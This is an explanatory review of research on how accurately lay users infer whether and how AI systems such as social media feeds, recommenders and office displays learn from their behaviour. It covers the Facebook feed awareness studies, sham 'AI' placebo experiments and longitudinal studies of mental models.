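# How accurately lay users infer the way AI systems learn from interaction alone

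## What there is to infer about a learning system, and how accuracy is measured

A learning system is software, or a machine controlled by software, whose behaviour changes with experience. Examples include video feeds, music recommenders and robots that improve at a task by trial and error. Chatbots partly fit this definition, since they adjust their replies to what a user has already typed, and some carry details over to later conversations. Most people who use such products are lay users, meaning they have no training in how engineers build them. They still form beliefs about whether the product is learning, what it learns from and what it will do next, and they act on those beliefs. For example, viewers who are tired of cooking videos may press "Not interested", or may scroll past the videos quickly, hoping the feed will respond to how fast they scroll.

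These beliefs concern the system's learning dynamics, or how its behaviour changes with experience. They include which signals it learns from, by what rule, how fast and for how long. Mistaken beliefs about how an AI system works can cause harm. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* describe a programmer who believes that a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software) cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. That list tells version-control software which files to leave out, but does not by itself stop an agent from opening them. The programmer may then unintentionally send confidential data to an outside company.

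### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's internal representation of a system, used to predict what it will do. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a chapter of a guidebook for designers, adds that the model includes an understanding of how one's own actions affect the system. For a system that learns, those effects are most of what a user has to infer.

An early account comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983). People form their models by interacting with a system, on this account, and keep modifying them until they get workable results. The models usually contain technical errors, and that need not matter so long as they function. Norman made six general observations:

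1. Mental models are incomplete.
2. People have little ability to "run" them, meaning to work through in their heads what the system would do.
3. The models are unstable, because people forget the details of a system they have not used for a while.
4. They lack firm boundaries, so people mix up similar devices.
5. They are "unscientific": people keep up superstitious habits that they know to be unnecessary, because the habits cost little.
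6. They are parsimonious, in that people will take extra physical steps to save themselves thinking.

Some of this came from watching people think aloud while doing arithmetic on hand-held calculators. All were reasonably experienced, and all cleared the calculator before each new problem, often pressing the button several times. Only one of the three types of calculator needed clearing. Norman thought the habit was sensible because it works on every calculator, so users don't have to remember which ones need it.

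A calculator is easy to form a mental model of because it stays the same while a person studies it. A user who is unsure what the clear button does could find out in a minute. But testing a learning system may change it, so the second trial may involve a slightly different system from the first.

A folk theory is an informal and often shared explanation of how a system works. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of semi-autonomous vehicles, takes the term from the psychologists Gelman and Legare, who say such theories help people predict and make sense of what they see. Sanchez and colleagues complain that researchers often use "folk theory" and "mental model" interchangeably. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) that folk theories are broader and include ideas about what the builders want. Folk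 theories also have more sources. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), on how fans try to steer platforms, lists gossip and community discussion alongside direct use. A viewer with a correct theory of a feed may therefore have read it somewhere, in which case the theory is poor evidence of what people can work out from interaction alone.

Beliefs of either kind can be accurate in two ways. Predictive accuracy is how often a person correctly predicts the system's behaviour. Structural accuracy is how well the person's account of how the system works matches how it actually works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction in *From Use to Oversight*. They call a mental model functional if it covers how to use a system and structural if it also covers how the system works.

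Someone can accurately predict a system's output without understanding how the system works, or the reverse. Popowski and colleagues, who had people predict the output of 25 feed-ranking algorithms, observe that people can work a refrigerator's controls without knowing the thermodynamics of refrigeration. Most people could likewise guess whether a large language model will label a given post as political without knowing anything about the hundreds of billions of parameters that produce the label. Conversely, a viewer may know that a feed ranks videos by predicted watch time but be unable to say which video comes next, because they don't have the predicted times.

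### Six things a user might infer

People's beliefs about a learning system cover at least six separate questions, and a person can be right about one and wrong about another.

1. Whether the system adapts at all. The user can see outputs before and after some action of their own, and can notice a difference. A fixed system with some randomness in it will also produce differences, while a system that learns slowly may show none for weeks.

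2. How far it has learned. Here the user sees current performance, such as how many recommendations are welcome or how often a robot drops the cup. Good performance may reflect easy cases. Poor performance may reflect exploration, in which a system tries actions that it does not currently rate best in order to learn about them, so that a well-trained system can look like a beginner.

3. Which signals it uses. Users know their explicit signals, the feedback they give on purpose by pressing a button. They are much less aware of implicit signals, such as the seconds they spend on a video, and few interfaces display what the system has recorded. The two also tend to arrive together, since people who dislike a video both press the button and stop watching.

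4. What it is optimising. A user sees which outputs the system favours and never sees the score that it is trying to raise.

5. Its update rule, the procedure by which it changes itself after new data or feedback. All that reaches the user is a sequence of outputs, from which they might judge whether one event shifts the system a lot or a little.

6. How long and how widely a change lasts. The user can check whether a change is still there tomorrow, but only on their own account. A chatbot that accepts a correction may follow it for the rest of the conversation merely because the correction is in its context, the text it receives when it produces a reply. Its model weights, the numbers that training fixed and that determine how it responds, stay as they were, and other people's conversations are unaffected. To the person typing, a lasting change and a temporary one look the same that afternoon.

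### Why behaviour does not settle the learning process

Different learning processes can produce the same behaviour, and then no amount of attention to the behaviour will tell them apart. Suppose that a feed keeps an estimate V of a viewer's appetite for cooking videos and shows them in proportion to V. A common update rule moves the estimate part of the way towards each new signal:

V(new) = V(old) + α × (r − V(old))

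Here r is the latest signal, 1 for interest and 0 for none, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. In this example, V starts at 0.30. If α is 0.5 and only the button counts, one press of "Not interested" lowers V to 0.15. If α is 0.1 and the system ignores the button but counts quick skips, seven skips lower V to about 0.14. A viewer who has pressed the button once and skipped seven cooking videos gets nearly the same feed under both rules, and has no way of knowing whether the button has any effect.

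Trained analysts have this problem too. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a guide for psychologists, includes a test with five simulated decision-makers, each following a different model. Each chose 1,000 times between two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. The analysts then fitted all five models to each set of choices and counted how often the best-fitting model was the one that had generated the data. Their success rate was 100% for a random chooser, but only 30% for a learner that combined reward with a tendency to repeat its choices, when those choices were noisy. They did much better when there was less noise. Even with a perfect score, the method could only pick the best of the models they included. The analysts also had a complete record of choices and payouts, whereas a feed's user does not know which of their own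 actions counted as a reward.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, studied one such confusion. A learner may repeat its choices because it gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones, or because it tends to repeat itself regardless of outcome. When they simulated a learner that only had the tendency to repeat and fitted a model with unequal learning rates, the estimated rates were unequal even though the true rates were not. The opposite error also occurred. A third model that allowed for both processes could separate them. When Sugawara and Katahira applied it to two published data sets in which unequal learning rates had been reported, the finding held in only one. The learners in those data sets were people, but an observer of a machine's choices is in much the same position, and can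 sometimes resolve the ambiguity after considering both explanations and obtaining data that can separate them.

A system's goals are harder to infer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions, the rules that score each step a system takes, can fit the same behaviour even with unlimited data. One way to construct another reward function that fits is to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state and γ is the discount on future reward. This changes the score at every step but leaves the best course of action the same. The paper adds that the ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits leads to the same outcome in its intended use. For example, a viewer who finishes every video may be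 unable to tell a feed that maximises minutes watched from one that maximises videos finished, and confusing the two does that viewer no harm until longer videos appear.

That analysis assumes we know how an agent gets from goals to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) removes the assumption and concludes that one cannot infer an agent's goals from its behaviour without assuming something about how it plans. A run of bad recommendations in a feed, for example, might mean that the system is pursuing a good aim badly, or that it is effectively pursuing a different aim. Measurements from inside the system, which users of a phone app don't have, help a great deal. In *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (2020), researchers trained classifiers that could distinguish classes of learning rule using summary statistics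 of a network's weights or internal activity.

A system's output can also change for reasons unrelated to the user. A recommender may show fewer cooking videos because other people have lost interest in them, because the company released a new version, or by chance. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), on AI systems in the workplace, notes that people differ in whether they take an output to reflect their own personality and interests or outside circumstances such as other users' behaviour and software updates. Someone inclined to the first explanation will interpret changes they did nothing to cause as the system learning about them.

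### A feed with fewer cooking videos

Chance alone can halve the number of videos on a topic from one batch to the next, so a user may naturally conclude that a button worked when it had no effect. Suppose a feed shows 20 videos, 6 of them about cooking. The user presses "Not interested", and 3 of the next 20 are about cooking. That drop could have happened without the button.

Suppose the button did nothing, and each video still has a 30% chance of being about cooking. The probabilities of seeing 0, 1, 2 or 3 cooking videos in 20 are then about 0.001, 0.007, 0.028 and 0.072, which add up to roughly 11%. So about one user in nine would see a drop at least this large by chance. This calculation understates the role of chance, because it treats the 30% as known when it is an estimate from only 20 videos. If nine cooking videos were placed at random among 40 positions, the last 20 would contain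 three or fewer about 23% of the time.

The drop is still evidence of a sort. Exactly 3 in 20 is about 3.4 times as likely if the true rate has fallen to 15% as it is if the rate has stayed at 30%, and a user with other grounds for trusting the button is not foolish to believe in it. A firm conclusion needs far more videos. By the usual convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and should catch a real change 80% of the time (its "power"). Rismani and colleagues used these same two figures to decide how many people their experiment needed. For a fall from 30% to 15%, the approximate number of videos in each batch is

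(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.30 − 0.15)² ≈ 118

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5% and 80%. That makes roughly 120 videos before the press and 120 after. The formula also assumes that each video is an independent draw, which is doubtful for a feed that serves similar videos in clusters.

Nobody browsing for pleasure keeps such a tally, and a user who did would learn only that the rate had fallen. Over 240 videos they would also have skipped, liked and lingered, and any of that might have caused the fall. Isolating the button's effect requires two accounts that behave identically except that only one presses it. Many audits work this way. An audit tests a system from outside, often using automated accounts whose behaviour the researchers control.

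### How researchers elicit and score beliefs

To measure how accurate a belief is, a researcher has to find out what the person believes and compare it with a standard. Norman warned that the first step only ever gives the researcher a model of the person's mental model. Methods vary widely. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that the choice of method depended more on the kind of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is. Some of the studies test understanding of one system, while others collect lay theories about a whole class of systems, where there may be no single right answer to score against.

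The obvious methods to start with are interviews, thinking aloud during use, and "teach-back", in which participants explain the system in their own words. These methods bring out reasons that the researcher had not anticipated. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, warn that the results depend heavily on the interviewer's skill and take a long time to analyse, and that people tend to overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Explaining a system also improves one's understanding of it, so an interview halfway through a study may teach participants something they would not have learned from interaction alone.

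Drawings and diagrams show which parts a person thinks a system has and how they think those parts connect. They are less suited to showing how much or how quickly the person thinks the system changes after each event. Card sorting, where participants group concepts by similarity, is even less suited to studying beliefs about learning because, as Hoffman and colleagues note, it can yield little about events and processes.

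Questionnaires are quicker to score. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) divides their questions into tests of fact, predictions of what the system will do, and requests for a free explanation, but reports that researchers have no shared guidelines for designing them. A score of 70% in one study may therefore not be comparable to 70% in another.

Prediction tasks come closest to measuring predictive accuracy. The researcher shows the user a new case, asks what the system will do, and checks the answer. The result depends on which cases the researcher picked and on how often a guess would be right, which is 50% when there are two equally likely options. Because a right answer can rest on a wrong reason, Hoffman and colleagues want each prediction to come with a confidence rating and an explanation, and Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*,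 recommend interviews after the experiment. *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction* (2021) argues for also using logs of how people play a game with an AI, which may reveal expectations that the players never put into words. But a log does not show whether a player did well by understanding the AI or by habit or luck.

These measures often give different results. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams did not predict better, and another in which operators ran a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding it. They advise using more than one method. How well users predict a system's behavior should therefore not be treated as a measure of how well they understand its structure.

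Measuring structural accuracy requires a reference account. Hoffman and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a car's cruise control. They break an expert's explanation into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions, then calculate the share of these that the user's explanation also contains. This measures completeness better than importance, since omitting the magnet on the drive shaft lowers the score as much as omitting that the device controls the car's speed.

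The reference account may itself be incomplete or fail to match the product people used. Program code is the best record of an update rule, but it may not show what the system has learned from its data, and researchers may have read a different version from the one in use. A developer's description can cover signals that no outsider could detect, but it may omit others. An audit tests the running product, but only for the signals the auditors thought to vary, during the weeks it ran, and with accounts that may not behave much like people. When a user's belief conflicts with an old audit, the user may be wrong, or the product may have changed since.

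## Recognising whether a system adapts: Facebook's feed and sham adaptive systems

The first of the six questions is whether a system adapts at all. A user can get this wrong by failing to notice adaptation that exists (a miss) or by believing that a system adapts when it does not (a false alarm).

Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, holds that the rates of these errors depend on how well people can tell the cases apart and on how readily they say yes. A common measure of the first is

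d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of adaptive systems that a person correctly calls adaptive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of fixed systems that they wrongly call adaptive. Sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose a user has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. The user then reads in an advertisement that every product now runs on AI, and their hit rate rises to 93% and their false-alarm rate to 42%. They miss far fewer adaptive systems, but d′ is still 1.48 + 0.20 = 1.68, so they are no better at telling adaptive systems from fixed ones.

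None of the studies below measured the rates of both misses and false alarms in the same people. The evidence on misses comes from ordinary use of Facebook, while that on false alarms comes from experiments in which researchers misled participants into believing that a system was responding to them.

### Facebook users who thought they saw every post

By the mid-2010s Facebook's News Feed showed people only some of their friends' posts, which an algorithm chose using each person's connections and activity on the site. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, recruited to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. All but one used Facebook every day. The interviewers asked them to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public story,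 and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered the feed, and said the story would appear.

These 25 people knew they missed posts. They thought this was because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely, and that a missed post would still be there if they went back.

The researchers then used an application called FeedVis to show each participant what the filter had removed. One column listed everything the participant's friends had posted over a week or less, and a second listed only the posts that had reached the feed. Fifteen of the 25 participants were very surprised at how much longer the first column was. Eleven discovered they had been wrong about friends whose posts never appeared. Seven of those had assumed the friends did not post, and a few people thought a friend had left Facebook. Some had concluded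 that a friend was hiding posts from them because they were not close.

Those explanations were wrong but understandable. A friend who posts nothing and a friend whose posts the algorithm hides look the same in the feed, and people already know that friends sometimes stop posting. To tell the two apart, a user has to look elsewhere, such as on the friend's own page, and someone who has never considered that the feed might be filtered has little reason to check.

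The interviews mainly tested whether people knew about a filter, and someone could know about it without knowing that it learns. A filter that hid birthday greetings from everyone, for example, would not adapt to anybody. So the share of participants who did not realise that the feed responded to their own behaviour could have been higher than 62.5%.

Rader and Gray (2015), a survey from the same year, gave a very different impression. It asked people whether their News Feed showed them every post their friends created. IntoTheMinds' *Facebook : how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, a marketing blog's summary of both studies, reports that 73% felt some posts were hidden, but only 20% suggested an algorithm might be choosing them. Part of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the question, since asking whether a feed shows every post suggests that it may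 not. The 20% figure suggests that many respondents suspected posts were going missing without knowing what was removing them.

### How some of them worked it out

Of the 15 participants who knew about the filter, three had heard about it from other people or the news. Seven reasoned that there had to be one because their friends posted more than anybody could read. Twelve had compared how often different friends appeared, and one said that only about 30 of some 900 friends ever seemed to turn up. Some participants gave more than one of these routes. Most of those who made comparisons had also correctly inferred, from using Facebook, that visiting a friend's page, or liking and commenting on their posts, tended to bring more posts from that friend.

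Time spent on Facebook did not by itself produce this knowledge. Eslami and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the two groups in years of membership, number of friends, or the share of friends' posts that the feed displayed. The differences lay in what people did with the site:

- Participants who knew about the filter opened Facebook about 27 times a day on average, with a very wide spread, against about 7 times for the others.
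- All of them posted, whereas the unaware group included people who only read.
- All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter. Facebook gave page managers figures on how many people each post had reached, and those figures suggested that something was selecting the audience.
- All six participants who had never adjusted their feed's settings were unaware of it.

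The researchers concluded that without outside information, people need active engagement to learn that an algorithm exists. That may be true, but the data don't establish it. Awareness may have led to some of the engagement, since someone who knows about a filter has a reason to change its settings. With 15 people in one group and no experiment, the study cannot separate the two effects.

Participants' views changed quickly after they saw the FeedVis display, and in more than one direction. Nineteen were dissatisfied or angry to see the hidden posts. When the researchers let participants re-sort their friends into "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly" shown, they moved 43% of their friends on average. But they moved only 17% of individual posts when given those to re-sort, and by the end 21 of the 40 participants had come to appreciate the filtering. The researchers wrote to everyone two to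 six months later. Of the 30 who replied, 83% said they used Facebook differently, and 21 people were now trying to influence what their feed showed, for instance by liking posts more selectively. The study had no control group, and all of these results are self-reported. They also provide little evidence about accuracy, because people who have just learned that a system adapts may still be wrong about what it adapts to.

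*First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), a second paper from the group, identifies ten folk theories about the feed in interviews with 40 Facebook users. Karrie Karahalios, one of the researchers, listed a "personal engagement theory" first among the main ones in a talk, according to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios* (2017). The comparison of cases later in this report covers where such theories come from and how often they are right.

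Powers (2017), in *New Research Shows Students Are Largely Unaware of News Personalization*, still reported that students mostly did not know about news personalisation, but none of these studies measures awareness today. The signs of adaptation that users can notice have also changed as interfaces have changed. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, list buttons such as "More like this" and "Not interested in this post", whose labels strongly imply that the feed will respond. They add that platforms seldom document exactly what such buttons do or offer an easy way to check. Users who read the labels are less likely to miss real adaptation, but more likely to believe the feed has adapted when it hasn't.

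### Word puzzles that did not adapt

Researchers can measure false alarms, where users perceive adaptation that isn't there, by telling them that a fixed system adapts. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, recruited 369 people online to unscramble 20 words, and analysed data from 255. They told one group that the difficulty would not adapt. They told a second group that the puzzles would get easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones. They told a third group that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjust the puzzles to their stress. In fact, everyone got the same 20 words in random order.

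Afterwards, participants rated how much the puzzles had adapted to their performance, on a scale from 5 to 35. The group told there was no adaptation averaged 17.4, the error group 23.5 and the webcam group 21.3. The error and webcam groups were 0.90 and 0.55 standard deviations above the first group, conventionally a large and a medium effect. On a second scale, for adaptation to stress, only the webcam group scored significantly higher than the group told there was no adaptation (19.1 against 15.1). Everyone got the same puzzles, so the descriptions must have produced these differences, and people mostly reported the kind of adaptation the researchers had described to them.

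Kosch and colleagues conclude that participants did not check the system. The error group could have checked, because they knew the supposed rule, but an informal check might well have misled them. People tend to fail on long words, and after a long word the next one is usually shorter, whatever the system is doing. Suppose word lengths from three to eight letters were equally common. After a failed seven-letter puzzle, the next would be shorter about four times in six and longer only once. After a solved four-letter puzzle, it would be longer about four times in six. This pattern looks just like the rule the researchers had described, but it comes from regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme draw to be followed by a more ordinary one. To check properly, a participant would need to compare the puzzles that followed errors with those that followed correct answers, and would find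 no difference on average. At the group's accuracy of about 70%, each participant would have had around six errors to use in this comparison.

The researchers also removed 75 people who could not answer three questions about the study and the descriptions. Those who remained had read the descriptions carefully and remembered them, so they were more likely to be influenced by them. The exclusion was sensible in a test of what descriptions do, but it makes the result a poor guide to how often people see adaptation when nobody has suggested it.

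In a second experiment, 75 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam AI. They expected to solve about 24 of 40 with it and 21 without, a difference of 0.32 standard deviations, but they solved 61.2% with it and 60.8% without. After doing the puzzles, they lowered their ratings by about the same amount in both conditions, so they still rated the AI condition higher. They had learned that the task was harder than they thought, but had not realised that there was no AI.

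### Later sham experiments

The effect appears even when people are told that the system works badly. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) had 64 people without a computer science background identify letters shown for a twentieth of a second. Participants believed that an AI would adjust the pace to their stress, which electrodes on their fingers supposedly measured. The researchers told about half of them that this AI had improved earlier users' performance, and the rest that it was unreliable and had made performance worse. Both groups expected to do better with it. Across estimates made before and after the task, participants put their score at about 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without. An online follow-up with 90 people tested only the negative description. Even those who had to show that they understood it still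 expected to be faster with the AI, though not to give more correct answers. Participants seem to have already expected AI to help them, so that the word "AI" was enough to raise their expectations.

Participants' reactions also did get faster in this experiment, and they could have misread why. Reactions were 7 milliseconds faster with the AI supposedly on (604 against 611), an effect of 0.12 standard deviations. Practice had a larger effect, with reactions speeding up by 23 milliseconds, or 0.39 standard deviations, from the first half of the session to the second. Half the participants used the "AI" in the second half, so practice made them faster with it, and they could easily have given the AI the credit.

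It is less clear how many participants believed in the AI. When the researchers asked them after revealing the truth, 27 of the 64 said they had believed in it fully, 27 partly and 10 not at all. Some of that doubt may be hindsight. The small gain in speed was no greater among the believers, which weakens the case that belief caused it.

The most recent of these studies produced a weaker effect. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary office mouse. They told the students that machine learning would smooth and speed up the pointer in one condition, and that a sensor on the hand would help control it in another. They also staged a minor set-up error to make the connection to the AI convincing. On a scale from 1 to 7, expected performance rose from 3.6 for the plain mouse to 5.6 for each of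 the "AI" versions. After use, though, ratings of workload and usability showed no reliable benefit, and speed and accuracy did not change.

In the interviews, however, most participants said they had noticed some AI support. They called the pointer "smoother" and "faster", and a few complained that it overshot the target. Several wondered whether the improvement came from practice instead, but nobody suspected a deception, even when the interviewer asked about it directly. Almost all of these students came from technical or related subjects, so a technical education did not prevent this mistake. The interviews may partly reflect politeness towards a researcher who had just described the technology at length. Still, they produced many false alarms, while the rating scales showed little sign of any. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that the ratings stayed low because participants were so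 used to computer mice.

### A mood meter that moved at random

The participants discussed so far could do little to test the system, but those in *Dice in the Black Box* (Springer, Hollis and Whittaker, 2017) could test theirs as often as they liked. They wrote about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally, while a gauge called the E-meter supposedly showed how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge actually moved at random with each word of more than four letters, with a slight bias that carried it slowly towards one end. Of the 12 participants, the first four helped the researchers fix problems with the design, and the other eight came from Reddit. Their median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". This was a small pilot, and the researchers presented the meter as reading people's feelings, not as learning over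 time.

Even so, the comments show how a test can go wrong. Several participants typed words to see what would happen. One tried "father" and then "trust", saw the needle rise both times, and concluded that the algorithm linked both words with good things. Springer and colleagues write that a short experiment should be enough to expose the meter, and they attribute the meter's success largely to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. But two words are too few, because a needle that is equally likely to go up or down will seem to respond correctly to both a quarter of the time. A user could do much better with six words, three happy and three sad. The chance that a random needle responds correctly to all six is at most 1 in 64, even if it favours one direction.

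Vague and personal outputs can also seem more accurate because users can choose what to compare them with. One participant thought their writing was close to neutral, while the meter had read it as strongly negative. But the participant had had a hard week, so the reading could still seem right about them. If an output has an even chance of matching the text and a separate even chance of matching the writer's real mood, it will match at least one of them 75% of the time. Outputs will seem right even more often if users excuse the poor ones, as another participant did by saying "I did not give it enough to work with". Users can't choose the comparison or make such excuses for a specific prediction such as "the next puzzle will have four letters".

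People may defer to a system's reading of their mood even though they know their own moods better than it does. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work on KnowMe, a program that inferred personality from social media posts, whose users hesitated to correct its description of them even when they disagreed with it. Acting on a false reading may also make it look true. Around 2014 the dating site OkCupid showed some users high compatibility scores regardless of the real ones. Hsu and colleagues recount that those users were almost twice as likely to start and keep up a conversation. A good conversation would look to both people like proof that the site had understood them.

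### Feed controls that did nothing

The sham closest to everyday use is a control on a social media feed. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues ran an interview study and an online study of feed settings that are hard to verify. One was a slider that claimed to adjust how popular the posts in a Twitter feed would be, but in one version it only shuffled them. People were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. When the results were not what they expected, they often blamed themselves, which kept them from noticing that the slider was useless. Facebook users who blamed their own scrolling for missing posts made a similar mistake, but it kept them from noticing a real filter.

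Hsu and colleagues found a much smaller effect on satisfaction when they returned to the question. They identified several possible explanations for the original result. People might enjoy a feed more because they expect the slider to improve it, because they have learned to find clicking rewarding, or because they like having a control even if they don't use it. The sham slider might also have had a real effect, if people found a shuffled feed more interesting than a chronological one. Their experiment used a probability sample of 762 US adults, who browsed a Twitter feed with a working slider, a sham slider or none, and varied the order of the posts independently of the slider. The sham slider raised satisfaction only slightly. A follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

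Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, which fits the first explanation and none of the others. The comparison is not quite fair, because participants chose whether to use the slider, and those who expected more from it were probably more likely to do so. Satisfaction is also an indirect measure of belief, since people can like a feed better without thinking the slider did anything, or believe it worked and dislike the result. Audits of TikTok and YouTube can help to answer the separate question of whether the real buttons on commercial feeds have any effect.

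### Whether the belief came from behaviour or from instructions

In nearly all of these false alarms, participants first got the idea that the system adapted from the researchers or from a label on the screen. What they then saw supported the idea, or at least didn't contradict it. The word puzzles got easier after errors, practice made people faster, and a random needle agreed with some of the words. Participants often interpreted the system's behaviour with care, but they were looking for a pattern that someone had already described to them, and something like it would have appeared in the data even without adaptation.

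It is much less certain whether people also see adaptation when nobody has mentioned it. The nearest evidence in these experiments comes from the group that Kosch and colleagues told there was no adaptation. Asked whether the puzzles had "adapted well to the task difficulty", they averaged 3.5 out of 7, only slightly on the side of disagreement even though they had been told the answer. Some may have taken the question to mean that the difficulty was about right. Related research gives some reason to doubt that people see their own influence everywhere. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which being able to choose, say, one's own lottery ticket rarely made people feel more likely to win.

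A better test would not describe the system to participants. Researchers could give half of them a system that adapts and the other half one that varies at random, then ask everyone after an hour, and again after a week, whether the system had been responding to them. This would give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for the same task. Repeating the test with two more groups who first read that the system uses AI would show whether the label helps people tell the two systems apart or only makes them more likely to say yes.

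## Weeks of unaided use: an office display, a music recommender and a thermostat

The sham experiments gave people little time to discover their mistakes. Someone who lives with a system for weeks sees far more of its behaviour and could use what they see to correct a wrong mental model. Between 2007 and 2013, researchers studied whether this happens with an office display, an internet radio and a home thermostat. All three products are now obsolete, but the studies remain useful because they followed people's beliefs over time and had at least some record of how each system worked. More recent long-term studies mostly measure other things.

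### Guesses that faded and models that stayed

Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007), in *How it Works*, put screens outside the offices of four managers in a university's human resources department. Each screen used a colour between red and green to show an estimate of how interruptible the manager was at that moment. Eight of the managers' staff, none of whom knew any programming, took part for six weeks. The researchers interviewed them once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about a week apart, and compared their accounts of the system with how it actually worked.

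The system had done its learning in advance. For three months, a program asked each manager once an hour how interruptible they were, and used their computer to record typing and mouse movements, window activity, nearby wireless access points and sound in the room. The system then kept the combinations of these signals that best predicted the managers' answers, and in tests it matched those answers 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers then stopped it from learning any further so that they could compare everyone's beliefs with a fixed standard. The study therefore shows how well people worked out what the system had learned from, but can't show whether they would have noticed it learning.

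At first, participants listed many things the system might be sensing. A common guess was the manager's calendar, which the system could not read. It also could not tell whether the door was open or anyone was in the room. The lists got shorter over the weeks, and a significantly larger share of what remained was correct. But participants named about two correct sensors in both the first and last weeks, so they had dropped wrong guesses without discovering anything new.

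Their reasons for dropping a guess varied in quality. One participant correctly ruled out cameras, but only because they seemed "too Big Brother", not because of how the screen behaved. Another ruled out sound because the screen didn't change after she had a conversation in her manager's office. Her test was sensible, but her conclusion was wrong, because whether people were talking mattered for all four managers. When a system combines several inputs, one of them can change without noticeably changing the result.

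Beliefs about how the system turned its evidence into a colour hardly changed at all:

- Three participants thought that it compared the manager's current activity with past levels. This was the closest to the truth.
- Two thought that it recognised what the manager was doing and looked the activity up in a ranked list.
- Two thought that it worked through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the manager was on the phone.
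- One thought that the manager set the colour by hand.

The participant who believed the manager controlled the display manually kept that belief to the end. Asked why the screen might show red when the manager was free, they suggested that the manager had finished a task and not yet pressed the key. The screen listed up to three pieces of evidence for each estimate, such as typing, but the participant took these to be the manager's justification for the colour. Another participant, who had seen a display switch rapidly between colours, kept their existing theory and added a "confused" state to it.

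To test whether these lists of evidence helped, the researchers showed them to only one of the two office groups. The lists made no significant difference, but with about four people in each group, the comparison could only have detected a very large benefit. Except in the case of sound, participants who learned of a new sensor from the screen had nearly always stopped mentioning it by the following week. The interviews may have made participants' theories look more stable than they were, since someone who explained a theory one week had a reason to repeat it the next.

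### Fifteen minutes of teaching against five days of use

In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues studied a system that did respond to its users. AuPair was an internet radio with a library of about 36,000 songs. Users started a station by naming an artist, then adjusted it by rating songs, by saying what was wrong with a song, or by telling it to prefer or avoid certain descriptions. All 62 participants, only one of whom had any background in computer science, had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. Thirty had another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked, including how it judged whether two artists were similar and where it got its descriptions of artists. The researchers then asked everyone to use it for at least two hours over five days, however they liked.

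The researchers measured the soundness of each person's mental model, meaning its accuracy, with six multiple-choice questions on the first day and again on the fifth. A typical question asked which of four actions would best make a station play more artists like the Beatles, so the test was largely about predicting the effects of one's own feedback. The score was

soundness = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

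where correctness is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 1 to 4 according to how many answers the person could rule out. Scores could range from −24 to +24. Someone with four right answers at confidence 3 and two wrong ones at confidence 2 would score 12 − 4 = 8. Someone who guessed every answer and admitted it would average −3, because three guesses in four would be wrong.

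The taught group scored significantly higher on both days, and neither group's average changed significantly over the five days of use. However, the untaught group became more confident. Their average rating of how sure they were about how AuPair worked rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, while the taught group's went from 5.6 to 5.3. By the end, the two groups were about equally confident, although the taught group understood the system much better.

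The test probably makes the tutorial look somewhat more effective than it was. The researchers chose what to teach by going through each thing a user could do and describing AuPair's response, and the questions covered the same material. Still, people remembered it five days later.

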